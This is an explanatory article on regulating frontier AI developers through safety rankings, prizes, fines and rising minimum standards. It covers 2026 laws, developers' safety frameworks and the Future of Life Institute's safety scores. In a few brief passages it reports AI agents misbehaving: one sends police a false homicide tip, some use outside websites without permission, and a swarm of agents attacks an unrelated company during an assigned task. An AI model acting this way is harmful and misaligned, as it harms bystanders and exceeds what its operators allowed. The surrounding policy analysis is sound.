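# Ranking and rewarding AI developers on safety: race-to-the-top regulation and its limits

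## How a regulator could make developers compete on safety

Race-to-the-top regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is a policy idea in which a national regulator would compare AI developers on safety and give each a reason to outdo the others. In a race to the top, competitors gain by having higher standards than their rivals, whereas in a race to the bottom they gain by having lower ones. The idea mostly concerns frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose models. Safety here means preventing these models from doing serious harm. That harm could come from someone using a model to build a weapon or break into a computer network, or from a model acting in ways its developer did not intend and cannot stop.

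Most safety law sets a minimum standard that every developer must meet, whatever its rivals do. Writing one for AI is hard because the technology changes quickly and much of the expertise is inside the companies the standard would apply to. Competition looks attractive because the regulator only has to judge which developer has done better, without knowing in advance how safe a model can be made. Developers find that out by trying to beat one another.

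### Why the market pays too little for safety

A firm that rents a model from a developer can see its price and speed on the first day, but not whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen. Dangerous failures are rare, so months of ordinary use reveal little about them, and even everyday mistakes can go unnoticed. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), gave the example of an agent booking a flight. A tester who looks only at the final booking may mark the task as solved and miss a huge mistake that the agent made on the way.

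Outside experts are often no better able than buyers to judge a model's safety. In an opinion article, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) points out that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that testers with no relationship to the developers often cannot get full access to models. She also cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54 percent of respondents were wary of AI. This wariness does little to help careful developers, because the public cannot tell them from careless ones.

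Better information would solve only part of the problem. A buyer who knew everything about a model's dangers would still pay mainly for protection against the dangers to itself, and much of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call such harm an externality. American state bills on frontier AI set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and few of those victims would be the developer's customers. Smaller harms also fall on outsiders. The Associated Press reports that an AI agent recently sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. A false tip harms detectives and whoever it points to, who may never have bought anything from the developer. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of the harm, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

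### Three designs

The simplest thing a regulator can do is publish a ranking. The regulator puts every developer's models through the same tests, or inspects the same internal practices, and issues a safety rating, which is a score, grade or rank that compares developers or their models. It doesn't pay developers or forbid anything, so the rating's effect depends on how its readers respond. A bank may switch supplier, an insurer may raise a premium, or an engineer may decide to work elsewhere. A ranking therefore addresses buyers' lack of information about safety, but it addresses harm to people outside the sale only as far as its readers care about them.

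A regulator with a budget can go further and offer a relative reward, which a developer earns by doing better than its rivals rather than by reaching a fixed level. The reward may be money, faster approval, or public contracts. Faster approval is valuable only to developers that need approval, and the appeal of public contracts depends on how much a developer sells to government. Because the regulator offers the reward on behalf of the people an accident would hurt, the reward can give developers a reason to reduce harm that buyers ignore. The regulator also needs a test good enough to justify giving public money to one company and not to its competitor.

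The remaining design is a rising minimum, a standard that the regulator resets at intervals to the level the best performers have reached. The regulator measures every developer and announces that the best result will become mandatory for the whole industry in, say, two years. Laggards catch up or withdraw their models, and the regulator measures again. The leader gains because its rivals must now bear costs it has already paid. The method resembles yardstick competition, in which a regulator sets each firm's target from the performance of comparable firms. Its weakness is that a developer has a reason to hold down its result if it expects a good one to become tomorrow's obligation, and in an industry with only a handful of leading firms, all of them can recognize this incentive.

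### A worked example

In an invented example, two developers must each decide whether to be careful or hasty with their next model. Each earns 4 if both are careful and 5 if both are hasty, since neither has then paid for long tests. If only one is hasty, it reaches the market first and earns 7, while the careful one earns 2.

Without a regulator, each developer earns 3 more from haste than from care, whatever its rival does (7 instead of 4 against a careful rival, 5 instead of 2 against a hasty one). Both therefore choose haste. They would not sign even an enforceable pact to be careful, because each earns 5 when both are hasty and only 4 when both are careful. But their haste harms people outside the game. The developers' joint earnings fall by 1 each time one of them switches from haste to care (from 10 to 9 to 8), so each switch benefits society as a whole if a hasty developer harms outsiders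 by more than 1.

Suppose the regulator offers a prize of 4. If only one developer is careful, it gets the whole prize. If both are careful, they split it, and if neither is, nobody gets it. A developer with a hasty rival earns 6 by being careful (2 plus the prize of 4) and 5 by being hasty. A developer with a careful rival also earns 6 by being careful (4 plus half the prize), but 7 by being hasty. So one developer turns careful and the other stays hasty.

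The numbers don't determine which developer is careful and which is hasty. If the two must choose at the same time and can't coordinate, the only symmetric solution is for each to be careful half the time, so both are hasty a quarter of the time.

A prize below 3 changes neither developer's behavior, and a prize between 3 and 6 makes only one of them careful. Both are careful only when the prize exceeds 6, because half the prize must be worth more than the 3 a developer gains by rushing.

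A fine on haste gives both developers enough reason to be careful once it exceeds 3. A hasty developer pays the same fine whatever its rival does, so the incentive isn't halved as it can be with a prize. The fine is also cheaper for the public, because nobody pays it when both developers are careful, while the prize costs the regulator more than 6 every time.

A ranking could match the fine if customers acted on it. Suppose that publishing the ranking moves business worth 4 from a hasty developer to a careful one, and moves nothing when the two are alike. The careful developer then earns 6 and the hasty one 3, and care becomes the better choice against either kind of rival. The threshold is again 3, because the developer that falls behind loses business it already had, whereas under the prize a hasty developer keeps all of its 7 and only misses a bonus.

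| | No scheme | Prize of 4 | Prize of 7 | Fine of 4 | Ranking that moves 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful: each earns | 4 | 6 | 7.5 | 4 | 4 |
| They differ: the careful one earns | 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| They differ: the hasty one earns | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hasty: each earns | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Result | both hasty | one careful, one hasty | both careful | both careful | both careful |

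The example simplifies by assuming that the regulator can see directly how careful each developer is. A real regulator sees test results, which a developer may be able to raise without making anything safer. The example also assumes only two levels of care and two developers, who choose once and in one country. A real developer might move its work to a country without the scheme. The prize also has to be larger when there are more developers. If five share it and each still gains 3 by rushing, it has to exceed 15 before all five are careful.

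The largest omission is how much the public gains from one careful developer. Making one of two developers careful might remove about half the danger from accidents but almost none of the danger from misuse, since a criminal who wants help with an attack can use the other developer's model.

### Safer than rivals, or safe enough

The developer that wins the prize has been more careful than its rival, but it may still have released a model that nobody should release. Suppose that one model carries a 2 percent chance of disaster a year, its competitor carries a 4 percent chance, and the public would accept no more than 0.1 percent. The safer developer ranks top, and it could halve its risk and win by a wider margin the next year while still being at ten times the limit.

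A ranking also stays the same when every developer's safety declines by a similar amount. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contends that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. It adds that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. ARI is campaigning for stricter federal rules and the article gives no particulars, so the claim about the developers needs checking case by case. If it is roughly right, a ranking published throughout those two years would still have placed one developer first, even though all three were backing away from their promises.

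Even if every developer were safe enough, a ranking would still put one of them last, and that developer might lose customers for no benefit.

A rising minimum doesn't fit neatly into either of the two ideas. It binds developers like an absolute standard, but its level depends on what the best developer achieved, not on how much danger the public will accept. That level could be much stricter or much looser than the public would require. Competition between developers can't determine how much danger is acceptable, so someone has to decide that separately.

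### Law and institutions in December 2026

The laws that bind frontier developers so far mostly cover procedure and disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds the same four duties in all of them. A developer must have a safety framework that says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It must also publish that framework, at least in redacted form, assess the risks of its models, and take measures to reduce those risks.

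The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, but only Illinois requires developers to use an outside evaluator. California and New York ask them to disclose whether they used one. Under laws like these, two developers can both comply while taking very different amounts of care, and the more careful one gets no extra reward.

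Federal policy in the United States has been less settled. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House considered requiring review before release, then in June issued an order that set up voluntary early access to models for the government. According to CSIS, on 12 June the government also used an export control directive to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. It also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result a licensing scheme in all but name and wants a clearly defined procedure in its place. The June episode showed that Washington can speed up or delay a release when it chooses to. The designs above that reward developers with faster approval would depend on that power, used according to published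 rules.

In September, President Trump and leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". According to the Associated Press, his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

Two public institutes have the skills needed to compare developers. One of them, Britain's AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint carried in September. The institute had early access to Mythos, but it has no enforcement powers, companies give it access voluntarily, and its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements.

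The American counterpart has about an eighth of that budget, $10 million a year. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate models before release, which on paper is most of the access a national ranking would require. But these agreements are also voluntary, so a developer that expected to come last could decline to take part.

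### What governments already label, certify or compare

No public body in the European Union, the United States, Britain, South Korea or Singapore is known to rank frontier developers on safety or to reward the safest of them. Some existing schemes include part of what such a system would need.

South Korea has something like a reward in its AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that, under Article 35, companies offering "high-impact" AI should try to carry out an impact assessment, a study of how the system may affect people's fundamental rights, though the law does not require one. A government agency that intends to use such a product is to give priority to those that have undergone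 an assessment.

The Act also has an article on certifying AI for safety and trustworthiness. In *Korea's New AI Law*, Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano describe it as non-binding advice that Korean users should prioritise tested and certified systems. In public purchasing, the Act therefore favours assessed systems more clearly than certified ones.

Even so, this preference falls short of a relative reward for safety, because every seller with an assessment qualifies and a better result earns nothing more. Whether a system is "high-impact" depends on its field of use. The definitions in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Act's opening articles, list drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, among others. A frontier model comes under the preference only when someone builds it into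 a product for one of the listed fields.

The Act's penalties would not have the same effect as the fine in the worked example either, because they are capped at 30 million won (about $21,000), which is too little to matter to any frontier developer.

Another Korean rule, by contrast, rewards the use of AI whether or not it is safe. Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* reports that state bodies are to give priority to AI products when they buy, and that officials will not be liable for resulting losses unless they acted with intent or gross negligence. The ministry in charge planned to bring the detailed rules into effect on 21 July 2026.

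Singapore has gone furthest with labels. In May 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the government was discussing "nutrition labels" for consumer AI products with technology companies and might begin with a voluntary scheme. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding 'nutrition labels' to AI* (2026) reported her remarks and described such labels as a global first. On 20 July Singapore issued guidelines for chatbots. They are voluntary, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *IMDA Issues Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, and ask the company that offers a chatbot to put the essential facts on one information card. CNA's *Singapore launches 'nutrition label' guidelines for GenAI chatbots* (2026) says the card should cover what the chatbot can do, how safe it is and how it uses people's data. Each company describes its own product, and nobody grades it against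 others. Food labels help shoppers compare products because every maker reports the same quantities in the same units. Chatbot cards could do that only if companies reported results on the same tests.

Singapore is also working on the supply of testers. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported in May that a subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator would accredit testing firms after checking their technical competence, standing and finances. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the regulator announced the scheme in October. The scheme certifies only the testing firms, so AI developers and their models receive no mark.

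Singapore's closest thing to an official league table covers social media. Each year the government assesses named services on how thoroughly and effectively their safety measures meet a code of practice. CNA's *'Nutrition labels' for AI apps among measures being studied* describes the report published in March 2026, which covered six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Teo compared an unsafe service to an unsafe make of car and said the authorities would have to think seriously about removing it. This approach combines a public comparison with the threat of a minimum standard, and a regulator could use it outside social media.

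In the United States, CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, but it stopped. In August, members of Congress began asking why, and by November the centre still had no permanent leader. The Associated Press contrasted this with federal regulation of cars, in which officials crash-test vehicles, publish the data and set national standards.

Some comparative testing continues through a partner. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISSI, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale, not CAISSI, tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent. A safety ranking would be hard to build from such a test because the questions have both harmless and dangerous uses, so a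 high score may mean a more useful model, a more dangerous one, or both.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the safeguards of four widely used AI platforms in spring 2026. However, MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the office did not name the platforms in its detailed findings and agreed that its tests did not support comparisons among them.

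## What developers did without a regulator: safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long argued that developers can raise one another's safety standards even when no regulator ranks or rewards them. In its view, a company that builds carefully and still makes money shows that caution is affordable, which puts pressure on its rivals to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the goal as getting AI companies to compete on safety.

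Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the pressure works partly through hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that rivals can copy, and risk analyses that Amodei expects to improve public oversight.

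Safety practices are more likely to sway recruits than customers, because an engineer weighing two job offers may well know which company takes testing seriously. But the evidence that such practices help with hiring is Amodei's own recollection, which refers to the practice only as "X". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values, so rivals may misjudge how much X matters to recruits.

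Amodei admits that a developer's staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks a developer can raise its rivals' safety standards more effectively when it leads, but can still do so from behind. This gives thezvi, who considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, a reason to doubt that leading is worth the acceleration.

### How the frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best available test of the race-to-the-top argument, because Anthropic published the first one and the dates of its rivals' responses are known. Anthropic released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI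 Safety Levels, defining levels 2 and 3 in detail and leaving the higher levels mostly undefined.

Anthropic (2026) wrote, when announcing the policy's third version, that it had wanted the policy to encourage other developers to adopt similar ones, which might become industry standards or inform laws. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is accurate for OpenAI, whose first framework also dates from 2023, but DeepMind took eight months. These dates come from *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit. The brief counts thirteen organisations with a published framework by October 2025.

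| Developer | First framework | Provision for relaxing safeguards because of other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Extreme emergencies only at first, broader from October 2024 |
| OpenAI | 2023 | Added April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Added February 2025, partly removed September 2025 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Implied from the start |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Implied from the start |
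| Amazon | February 2025 | Implied from the start |

Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's and may not have resulted from competition. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among them, and all three published theirs that month. The promise was voluntary, but governments had organised it and set the date. Amodei's account fits the early adoptions better than these later ones.

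The number of safety frameworks doesn't measure how well developers' safeguards work. Anthropic has some evidence about its own. To meet its level 3 standard, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It switched on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. It also reports that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. That would improve actual protection, though Anthropic gives no figures for how much harder misuse became at any company.

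### Clauses that depend on rivals

As frameworks spread, several developers wrote exceptions into them. Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because the risk it added would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

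OpenAI's April 2025 clause sets more conditions for relaxing safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information showing that it is. Meta's definition of danger can also depend on what rivals release. A Meta model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model, so in principle a similar model from a rival could keep Meta's below the threshold. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this test.

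There is a sensible argument for such clauses. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on a developer's own model cost money and may prevent very little. But this holds only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three. The argument is weaker still for accidents. The more people use a model that gives bad medical advice, the more people it harms, whatever other companies are selling. Williams and colleagues also note that if one poorly controlled model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the danger.

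A developer would also have to measure its rival correctly. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, had crossed the company's own threshold. Judging another company's model is harder, because companies keep some of their safeguards secret. A developer can therefore underestimate its rival's safeguards in good faith and cut its own too far.

An invented example shows how standards could fall one step at a time. Three developers have equally capable models. A and B each block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and C blocks 90 percent. Suppose each developer may go 5 points below the weakest model on the market, on the grounds that the extra risk is small. (The real frameworks contain no such figure.)

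| Step | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | The weakest model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| A compares itself with C | 85% | 95% | 90% | 15% |
| B compares itself with A | 85% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| C compares itself with B | 85% | 80% | 75% | 25% |
| A compares itself with C | 70% | 80% | 75% | 30% |

Each developer keeps its promises and adds only 5 points to the rate at which the weakest model already answers dangerous requests. After four such steps, the weakest model answers three times as many of these requests as it did at the start.

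OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival would stop this slide. If everyone followed it, A and B could drop only to just above 90 percent, and C would have no grounds to drop at all. The condition fails if a developer measures a rival's model badly. Suppose A believes that C blocks 80 percent when it actually blocks 90. A drops to 82, thinking it is still the more protective of the two, and becomes the new weakest model for B and C to compare themselves with. The condition also fails if a developer with no framework releases a model that blocks 50 percent, since the other three may then all drop to just above 50 at once.

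In the earlier example of two developers, the clauses would not deter either one from lowering its standards. Each knows that the other could follow, but the one that turns hasty first comes out ahead even after its rival copies it.

The brief describes what these clauses permit and reports no case of a developer using one. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, DeepMind added one four months later, and OpenAI added one two months after that. The timing doesn't prove that developers copied one another's exceptions, or their frameworks. But if Anthropic's example helped to spread the frameworks, it may have helped to spread the exceptions too, which complicates the case for a race to the top.

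### Version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to manage the risks adequately. It also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances.

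Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. One is that capability thresholds, which it had expected to be clear, turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't enough to show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are out by the time such studies finish. The ambiguity is a bigger problem when a pause depends on the answer, because a company that must stop if its model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't.

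The other two reasons were that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and that the safeguards Anthropic had outlined for its higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose.

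In assessing its influence, Anthropic counts the rivals' frameworks and the laws that followed as successes, but concedes that the thresholds did little to create agreement about the risks. Some rivals imitated the level 3 safeguards, which Anthropic could afford alone, but it gave up the pledge at the higher levels, which it could not manage alone. Goodwill from recruits and customers seems to have been worth enough to justify the cheaper safeguards but not the most expensive ones.

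GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* judges that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". ARI's complaint about broken safety promises therefore has a good deal of support, at least for written commitments.

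The companies' actions later in the year were more cautious than their written policies. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Neither company was following an if-then pledge made in advance, so each chose when to act and can choose when to resume. Amodei presents Anthropic's recent measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

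A second test of whether rivals follow came that same autumn. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. OpenAI made the same promise, and the White House accord soon recommended similar steps. The promise spread in weeks, whereas rivals had taken many months to adopt a safety practice in 2023 and 2024. But thezvi writes that the developers have fallen short of it, letting evaluators in but withholding full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

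### Safer, but not every developer and not by enough

If Amodei is right about hiring and every competitor feels the pressure, developers would be safer than they would otherwise be. But that would not make each of them safe enough, and one careless developer can do a great deal of harm. Meta published its framework seventeen months after Anthropic. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not. A developer that competes mainly on price, or gives its models away, may have little to lose by ignoring what Anthropic does.

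Defenders of voluntary frameworks reply that the frameworks were never meant to be enough on their own, and that they gave legislators something to work with. Anthropic says the principles behind them helped inform the rules on frameworks in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic is claiming credit for itself, and it is hard to establish how much it deserves, but the legal duties closely resemble what it had been doing since 2023. Voluntary practice can raise the legal minimum because it is easier for a legislature to require something when the largest companies already do it and nobody can call it impossible.

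But these laws mostly let each developer decide how strong its safeguards should be. Anthropic wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy such laws, and thezvi sees this as submitting one text for the law and keeping another "for real". Anyone who gives this reply also accepts the main point of the objection, since the laws are needed to make some developers follow.

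Amodei now accepts it too. In the second essay he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". According to Diario TI, his reason is that a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicines.

### The developers ask for binding rules

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international authority, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with the power to audit the most capable AI projects and restrict how companies deploy their systems. Under this proposal, companies could first adopt some of the authority's rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement them.

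On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked the US Congress to pass mandatory national AI safety rules before adjourning in December. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* lists testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting among the requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds evaluation gates, checks a model would face before deployment. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

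OpenAI had other reasons to want rules, or to be seen wanting them. Its agents had been using outside websites without permission, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Market leaders can also use regulation to burden rivals, although Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants the rules to apply to a small group of well-resourced developers, not to start-ups and researchers. OpenAI did not name a specific federal bill.

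Amodei's first essay appeared the same month. He had become convinced that developers must slow down because AI was starting to help build its own successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their assigned task. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, then common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He said that some agreements between companies to slow down are legally difficult and would need government support. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier development needed pacing.

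The second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law for frontier developers. They would have to assess the risks of a new model when they begin to train it or use it internally, not only when they release it. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier developer would have to host embedded evaluators. After building a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to create the next one, though it could use the model for safety work in the meantime. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless the models' safety had improved to match. Amodei would have a qualified agency, such as CAISSI, set the thresholds.

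None of these five principles would rank developers or reward the safest. After years of promoting competition on safety, Amodei is asking for a minimum standard that gets stricter as models become more capable. He would let states go further than the federal law, and he wants even developers who comply with that law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

OpenAI took a similar position in *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, which calls for shared standards so that more cautious developers aren't put at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It proposes capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has begun publishing its own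 progress on that measure. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

Some critics think this is far too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to Amodei's second essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi supports much of the proposal but doubts that a law could describe a risk report in enough detail to stop an unwilling developer from gaming it.

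## Published AI safety scorecards

Several private groups publish scorecards that rank frontier AI developers on safety. These are the closest existing thing to a regulator's ranking, since no government publishes one. The groups have no legal power, so a developer that responds to a grade does so because of what recruits, customers, journalists or legislators might think.

The Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers criticized the weakened pause pledges, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. The institute's president, MIT professor Max Tegmark, has said it is important to drive a race to the top among AI companies.

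### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies. The Institute chose them mainly by their models' rankings on a public leaderboard in April, but made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It then collected evidence on 37 indicators (specific questions about a company), grouped into six domains.

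| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How a framework identifies risks and what a crossed threshold triggers |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for keeping control of far more capable AI |
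| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for model behavior, incident reporting, positions on legislation |

Most of the evidence comes from public technical documents, research papers, policies and news reports up to 3 June 2026. To fill gaps, the Institute sent each company 35 questions on matters that developers rarely disclose, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Replying to the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators.

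Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics, then graded the companies from A+ to F. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. They graded against fixed descriptions of good performance, not against the other companies, so in principle every company could earn an A. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

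Anthropic's six domain grades in July 2026 were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. On the Institute's scale, these equal 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The published overall score is 2.66, probably because the Institute averages the domain scores before rounding them down to letter grades.

All six domains count equally, so a plan for controlling superhuman AI affects the final score no more than information sharing does. A company that raised its information-sharing grade from D to B would gain a third of a point overall, and could achieve much of that gain by publishing documents it already has.

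### Four editions

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) covered six companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and Meta got an F. According to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+ and xAI got a D-. Two more editions followed in 2025. In early December 2026, the institute still listed the July edition as its most recent.

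| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | Anthropic, C | Meta, F |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | Anthropic, C+ | DeepSeek, F |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | Anthropic, C+ | Alibaba Cloud, D- |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

The scores of the individual companies in the last three editions were as follows.

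| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
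| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The seven companies that appear in all three columns averaged 1.40 in the first, 1.64 in the second and 1.47 in the third. Anthropic's score has hardly moved. Of the eight companies graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta improved. These scores don't show that the Index has started a race to the top, but they don't rule it out. Reviewers may expect more from a company as its models become more dangerous, so a company could improve its practices and still get the same grade.

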